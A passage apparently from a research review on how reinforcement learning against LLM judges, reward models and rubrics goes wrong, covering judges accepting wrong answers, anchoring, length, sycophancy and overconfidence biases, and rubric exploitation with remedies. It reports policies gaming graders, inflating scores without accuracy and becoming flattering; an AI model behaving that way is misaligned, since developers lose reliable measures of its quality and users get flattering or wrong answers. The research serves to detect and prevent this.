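Zhou estimates the danger before training by multiplying the grader's false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The product is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which was 0.515 in the main experiment. It resembles the measure that Lyu and colleagues call exposure. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones at first, and training inflated its scores less.

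The result also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In two runs the pass rate didn't rise. In the other three it rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed about the same. The answers in those three runs also became longer, and 40% to 44% of them hit the length limit, up from 14%. The Qwen model's accepted errors had become shorter, so a developer who watched only for longer answers would have missed those errors.

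### Making the judge answer first

The judge's instructions already told it to solve each problem independently when it had no answer key. Zhou strengthened them, telling the judge to work out the solution before scoring and to reject an answer if it was uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

Zhou then made the judge write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The judge was the same Qwen3-4B model and could still see the policy's answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 3.5% with this method.

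Instructing a judge to recompute the answer fails because it doesn't guarantee a separate solution. The judge can follow the policy's working, repeat its mistake and report that the result is correct, or it can skip the calculation and just give a score. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same one, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them, so an independent judge would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The actual rate was about ten times that.

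Zhou's explanation is *anchoring*, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge's own solution toward it. The comparison doesn't fully distinguish this from the judge failing to attempt a solution. The standard judge had to give a score and then an explanation within 256 tokens, which left little room to work through the problem first. The remedy also changed the rule for accepting an answer from the judge's general impression to a match between two answers. The experiment shows that the combination works, but not how much each part contributes.

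*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) offers some independent support for anchoring. Seven of eight models shifted their verdicts when they were shown a score that an answer had supposedly received earlier. Here too, instructions didn't stop the judge from being influenced. For GPT-4.1 on one task, warning it about the earlier score made the shift 7% larger, and asking it to reason step by step made the shift 48% larger. However, the benchmark contained only 20 answers, and an earlier score isn't the same as a worked solution.

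Zhou also tried withholding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used its verdicts as the reward in three new training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so these short runs don't show that the method helps a policy learn.

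### What the judge has to know

A judge that commits to an answer in effect grades against it, so any mistake in that answer carries over into the grades. When Krumdick and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own answers to questions it had got wrong, its agreement with experts fell. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge without the necessary source material wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question apparently led the judge to settle on its own answer and reject those that disagreed. When given the relevant knowledge, it wrongly flagged 15%.

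A judge that knows too little and commits to its own answer first will accept fewer plausible wrong answers, but it will also reject right answers that differ from its own. If those rejections are concentrated in one kind of question, a policy that is allowed to abstain could learn to refuse all questions of that kind, as Yue and Vance's policies did with the capitals of former states.

Zhou tested how much ability the judge needs by having a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Picking the program the judge scored highest made the judge's scores less reliable, even without any training. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 58.8 points for the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

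| Judge | Gap without committing | Gap after committing to its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | not given | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | not given | 0.225 |

Committing to a solution helped the 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou concludes that committing helps all three larger judges, but two of them have no figure for comparison. The pattern was similar when the judges had to write complete programs instead of outlining a method.

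Even the better judges overestimated the programs by more than 20 points. One likely reason is that programs are harder to compare than whole numbers, since two correct programs can look completely different. For open-ended work, which has no single answer to match, Zhou suggests that a judge could first commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this for future research.

The method also depends on the judge and the policy making different mistakes. A judge that solves 93% of problems could still accept every wrong answer a policy gives, if the policy erred only on the other 7% and gave the same wrong answers as the judge. This didn't happen in Zhou's maths experiments, but the conditions were favourable. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as the judge, when it had to produce its own solution, but only 21% as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed. Most of the policy's errors were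 therefore on problems that the judge could solve. A policy free to reason would solve many of those problems itself, and the judge would probably share a larger proportion of its remaining errors.

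## How graders' tastes become tone, length and confidence

An answer key can show that a convincing answer is wrong, but not whether an answer is too long, too agreeable or too confident. Graders' tastes in these matters can become habits of the trained model in three steps: graders prefer answers with some feature, a reward model learns to score answers with that feature higher, and a policy trained against the reward model produces more of it. Researchers have seldom tested all three steps for the same habit, and at some steps the only evidence is a correlation.

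### Length

Reward models have tended to score longer answers higher since RLHF was first used on language models, according to a review by Lamparth and colleagues. Human raters favour length only slightly. When Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between answers by a rule that favours length, its choices matched about 57% of people's choices in two large collections of chatbot comparisons. But training can amplify a small preference. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF greatly increased a slight bias toward length in the preference data, and Park and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO could produce longer answers than those they learned from.

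The 57% figure is a correlation, and longer answers deserve some of the extra credit they get, as longer SAT essays did. When Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the training data for length, their reward model's failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. The growth in length during training is better evidence of cause, because researchers compare the same model before and after training, but it doesn't show how much of the extra text was useful.

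The preference for length is now weak in some reward models. Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked length among 64 answers to the same prompt. On general requests, the correlation was 0.17 for an older reward model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for four recent ones. Ordinary GRPO training against one of the recent models lengthened the average answer only from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have restricted the increase. Fein and colleagues (2026) found that developers' corrections for length had reversed the preference in some recent reward models and made their scores less accurate.

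### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe, even when that belief is false. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to favour an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

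In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This explanation fits the three steps, but a developer's diagnosis of its own product is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

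Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting policy endorses it in a share *p* of its answers. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

where A is the average of exp(reward / β) over the endorsing answers, C is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all of them. If the starting policy nearly always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a moderate bias in the rewards has little effect.

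The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the influence. Suppose half of the answers endorse the mistake. The correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of the endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 3. Correcting answers score higher on average (1 against 0.3), and with a strong penalty (β = 10) the share of endorsing answers falls slightly, to 48%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), it rises to 85%. A short or cautious training run could therefore reduce sycophancy even though a longer one would increase it.

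To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers endorsing a user's mistake and 64 correcting it, for each of many factual questions. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. Since only N changed, this is causal evidence for the last of the three steps.

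It is less clear why raters reward agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

Preference training can't fully explain sycophancy, because some of it appears earlier. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, ranging from base models (before any post-training) to released ones. They gave each version multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already leaned toward the suggested answer, and did so more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong.

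A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the odds by more than the model's initial preference for that answer. For example, a suggestion that multiplies the odds of the wrong option by ten changes the answer if the model favoured the right option by 5 to 1, but not if it did so by 20 to 1. Post-training made these preferences much stronger, often without making the models much more accurate. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though suggestions shifted the odds at least as much in most families. Counting only changed answers would understate how much suggestions influence the released models.

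Models learned to give way in conversation during post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model, even after only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and uses no grader's scores. Preference training then reduced the habit in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Comparing stages shows when a habit appears, but not which part of a stage produced it. Yao and colleagues also looked only at single-letter answers from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

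Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on warmer conversations, without any preference training, and the models affirmed users' incorrect beliefs about 40% more often. Graders who merely like a warm tone might therefore encourage sycophancy even if they don't prefer agreement.

### Confidence and guessing

The evidence that graders favour confidence is partly experimental. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers, and the effect held when the researchers varied the assertiveness themselves. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it stated higher confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one.

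The evidence for the last step is weaker. In Lamparth and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs, the policy's average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% afterwards. The runs were short, and nobody had measured whether that reward model scores confident answers higher.

A scoring rule can also encourage overconfidence, even when the grader has no preference for confident answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so even an unlikely guess is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

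Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty should be 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the corrected figure. The table gives the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always earns 0.

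| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Partial credit for abstaining works too. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer sets the same confidence threshold for answering as giving nothing for "I don't know" and deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

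In GRPO, the rule changes which answers become more likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one lucky right guess, four wrong guesses and three answers of "I don't know". Without a penalty for wrong guesses, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.47, while the wrong guesses and "I don't know" both get −0.35. With a penalty of 3, the right guess gets +1.34, "I don't know" gets +0.78 and the wrong guesses get −0.92.

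Kalai and colleagues' case rests on this arithmetic and on their survey of benchmarks. They didn't train models under different scoring rules, and a benchmark influences a model only through developers who train or select models to do well on it. They argue that a model already makes false claims after its first training on text, especially about facts that appear in the text only once. The scoring rule doesn't create these errors, but it does nothing to discourage guessing. A penalty for wrong answers also requires a grader that recognizes right ones. Training with a strict judge led Yue and Vance's policies to decline questions they could answer.

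### Words that raters prefer

Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) looks for the source by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before post-training and one after. Both versions continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words before post-training and 124.9 times after, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two versions also differ in other parts of post-training.

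Juzek and Ward then tested raters' preferences in an experiment. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom companies often hire to rate answers. Each person compared pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which contained more of the words that had become common. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of these words.

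A preference this slight can still matter. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the favoured abstracts about 0.1 points higher, because the logarithm of 52.4/47.6 is 0.096. In the earlier example with a weak KL penalty, a bonus of about that size raised a phrase from 2% to 75% of a policy's answers.

But the experiment doesn't show a preference for each word. When the version in the favoured style included "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, although "nuanced" had the largest increase of all. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the results, and suggest that the word may have stood out. They had also removed 21 notorious words, including "delve", from the test abstracts. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), with 201 participants from India, people seemed to dislike abstracts that contained "delve". Neither study trained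 a model on the raters' choices, so it remains untested whether training would turn a slight preference into a habit.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

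OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". This comparison rules out differences in topic, but the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters to produce both kinds of answer. Another is that developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

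This evidence is unusually direct for a commercial product, since OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the training samples and the users' conversations. But it comes from an audit after the fact. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, and it doesn't report a comparison in which only the reward changed.

### What a length penalty did to accuracy

Once developers know a reward model favours some feature, they can subtract points for it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting.

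| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Right answers, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

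The penalty shortened answers as intended, but with the larger penalty the model also answered fewer open questions correctly, stated more confidence, and gave less reliable signs of which answers were right. Only the penalty differed between the runs, so it caused these changes. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain because the 41% accuracy has a 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher, so a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges first, but they didn't test this directly. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the shorter answers may also have left out something that helped the model reach the right answer. They also didn't check whether the model declined more questions.

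The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, though the two could be linked in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They found only a correlation, with answers that endorsed the person's behaviour about 125 characters shorter than the others.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal substitution

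Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that the reward model's scores no longer rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed on such a set can always show whether a bias was removed or just moved elsewhere, even if the test includes a perfect measure of each answer's quality.

Their proof uses a simple case. Suppose a reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes the credit for length. If the three features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the correction changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

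change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

Both correlations are taken over the starting policy's answers. Rewarding length also increases whatever accompanies length in those answers, and removing the reward undoes that increase.

| Length with confidence | Length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
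|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

If a policy's longer answers are less confident, the first correlation is negative and the correction makes the policy more confident, as in the experiment. All four cases use the same test answers and scores, so the test must give the same result each time.

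The proof holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy, a developer who knows β can use the exponential formula to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

A correction may also shrink the reward scores overall. Tests based on rankings can't detect this, although it acts like a stronger KL penalty.

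To distinguish the outcomes, a developer has to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, or use each reward to select the best of several answers, and then compare the results for quality and for other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough if they include the features that matter. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting policy.

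They applied part of this test to a published correction that estimates how reward scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to general requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The share of selected maths answers that were right fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by at most 0.6 percentage points with the other four.

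Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these failures appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 reported better quality from the resulting policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out that another bias had replaced the corrected one. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality or didn't measure it. None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

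Many of these corrections may still have worked, but a gain on one measure of quality can hide a loss on another. In the experiment with the length penalty, looking only at the gain in multiple-choice scores would have hidden such a loss.

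## What rubrics fix and what they leave open

A length penalty corrects a judge's known preference for longer answers but leaves its other preferences in place. A rubric goes further by replacing the judge's general impression with separate verdicts on weighted criteria. Teachers have long marked essays in a similar way, called *analytic* marking, which scores each trait separately, whereas *holistic* marking gives the whole essay one score.

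### Marking traits separately

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tested whether analytic marking prevents halo effects. Six groups of 40 raters scored the same 2,000 school essays from 0 to 3. One group gave each essay a single holistic score. Another scored four traits: development of ideas, organization, voice and the conventions of writing. The other four groups each scored only one of these traits, so no rater's opinion of one trait could affect their score for another.

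The average correlation between traits was 0.54 when different people scored each trait and 0.67 when the same people scored all four. The correlation was higher in the second case for every pair of traits. The raters who scored all four also agreed less with each other on each trait. Lower agreement normally lowers correlations, so a halo effect probably explains the higher ones here, although the researchers did not assign raters to groups at random.

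A list of traits doesn't prevent a halo effect if one person scores the whole list. Using a separate rater for each trait takes four times as many readings and may add little information. Even with separate raters, the scores for ideas, organization and voice were too closely related to be useful separately.

Two raters agreed slightly more often with analytic marking. They gave the same score 54% to 61% of the time on the separate traits, compared with 52% for the holistic score. Earlier studies that Lai and colleagues review had conflicting results on which method is more reliable.

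The order of the criteria can matter too. When 11 newly trained raters scored 30 essays by learners of English, presenting the criteria in random order reduced the halo effect, but reversing their usual order did not. Winke and Lim (2015) tracked raters' eye movements and found that they looked longest at the first criterion in the table and least at the last. Zhang and colleagues found that automated judges can also be sensitive to position, using a small judge that read a whole list at once. Shuffling the list would at least prevent position from favoring the same criterion every time.

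### From a checklist to a reward

When a judge answers yes or no to each criterion, the usual formula is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. It labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They worded pitfalls so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake.

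One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, while Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why but doesn't show a calculation.

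| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
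| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

Every verdict is correct, yet the answer with five times the recommended dose scores slightly higher. The formula adds up the points, so correct working makes up for the dangerous conclusion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but it brings back the general impression that the checklist was meant to replace. In their experiments, the single score gave the best results overall.

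### What rubrics added

In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge gave a single score in every case, but the material it was given varied from case to case.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
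| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference helped about as much as a reference without a rubric, and combining the two helped more. Criteria written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise. Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important, and the smallest judge gained the most from them.

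In the main experiments, which used about 20,000 prompts in each field, rubrics with a single overall score beat scoring without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain may be overstated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored well on both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy had improved, because that test has an answer key.

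Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes later work that used answer keys for questions with a fixed answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalize mathematical solutions for faulty steps, which would be missed by checking only the final answer against a key.

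### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against such a rubric for longer. It distinguished between a checker that applies the rubric wrongly and a rubric that leaves out something important.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and another used the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but took no part in training.

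To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the checker's verdicts every 25 steps and identified the criteria it had newly credited. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
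| Incorrect share of new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Incorrect share of new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Some of these new credits would appear even if the policy had learned nothing, because its answers vary slightly each time and the checker makes mistakes, so the rise is more informative than the starting level. Part of the rise could also come from real improvements becoming rarer, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits.

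HealthBench scores give further evidence that training with the weaker checker made the policy worse. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Making the policy larger didn't help, since at 14 and 32 billion parameters the incorrect share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

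Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits into three types. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Checker's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the patient's weight and blood values, but the answer uses only the weight |
| Infers something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small dose without a reason, and the checker assumes the reason |
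| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The answer discusses careful dosing but never gives the dose |

The weaker checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions hardly changed during training. A stronger checker therefore reduces the number of errors without eliminating any of the types. Both checkers already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would address the first type more directly.

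### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

A developer could stop training when the panel's score peaks, but asking three expensive models to grade every checkpoint is costly. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable each answer was under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

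gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

They call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its context. At a gap of −0.10, a token is typically about 90% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

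Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker checker, the gap moved toward zero until about the middle of training, then stalled or reversed. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the checker's score kept rising until the end or nearly so.

The two runs with the stronger checker provide little evidence about whether the signal can warn of trouble, because all the scores peaked near the end. The useful evidence comes from the runs with the weaker checker, including those with larger policies. An error of 100 steps is also fairly large when the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. And since the signal measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, it probably can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

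### Meeting the criteria while getting worse

In the bicarbonate example, a dangerous answer scored well even though every verdict was correct. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical policy they had trained with the stronger checker. They had the three panel members compare its answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it.

With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

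| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The stronger checker reduced the fall in overall quality to less than half of what it was with the weaker checker in medicine, and to about a fifth in science. But even the best of the four trained policies, the science policy trained with the stronger checker, won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original model when judges had no rubric.

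The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. An automated classification of 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something undesirable or on the judge checking that a statement was true. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be wrong, irrelevant or too long.

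By the end of training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on rubrics with different weights.

Judges without a rubric can also be wrong. They may undervalue a medical detail that the rubric correctly requires, and much of the change they reported was in conciseness. But they favoured the shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain their preference. The fall in factual correctness is also harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

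HealthBench can't settle the disagreement because it also uses rubrics, and 76.1% of the rubrics' weight is on including things. The policy whose HealthBench score rose until the end of training also lost most comparisons made without a rubric. This is another reason to be cautious about the large HealthBench gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

All these measurements of quality depend on language models, which may share errors with the checkers. The panel members' verdicts matched human graders' about as well as human graders match each other, but that comparison covered single criteria, not overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, so the exact figures could change if the training were repeated. The main result is probably not an accident of one run, because the pattern was similar across two subjects.

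### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can learn a shortcut for satisfying a criterion if the shortcut earns the same reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by randomly choosing part of each rubric to leave out of the reward at each step. Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

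Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested on other questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
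| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria made the late decline smaller but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria left out. Stopping training at the peak would have helped much more, since the full-rubric policy's best science score was about ten points above the late score with criteria left out. But finding that peak requires a stronger judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

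Dropout adds almost no computation, because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call and the formula leaves out some of its verdicts. The best share of verdicts to leave out varied with the model and subject. On the medical questions, leaving out 60% lowered the late score by half a point. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences in medicine could be due to chance.

The mathematics helps explain why the benefit is limited. Suppose two answers lead their group by the same amount, one from a single heavy criterion and the other from ten light ones. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the first answer keeps either all its lead or none, while the second usually keeps about half. This makes the first answer's advantage about three times as noisy. On average, though, both keep half their lead, and GRPO largely restores the scale when it divides by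 the standard deviation.

Noise of this kind can slow a model in learning a trick that depends on one criterion, but over many steps the noise averages out and the undeserved credit remains. This would fit the smaller but continuing decline, although Yang, Guo and colleagues treat the noise argument only as an intuition.

Many rubrics also repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time, and doing so raised the stronger judge's scores further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers instead lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

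### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for gaps in each rubric before any policy can exploit them. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

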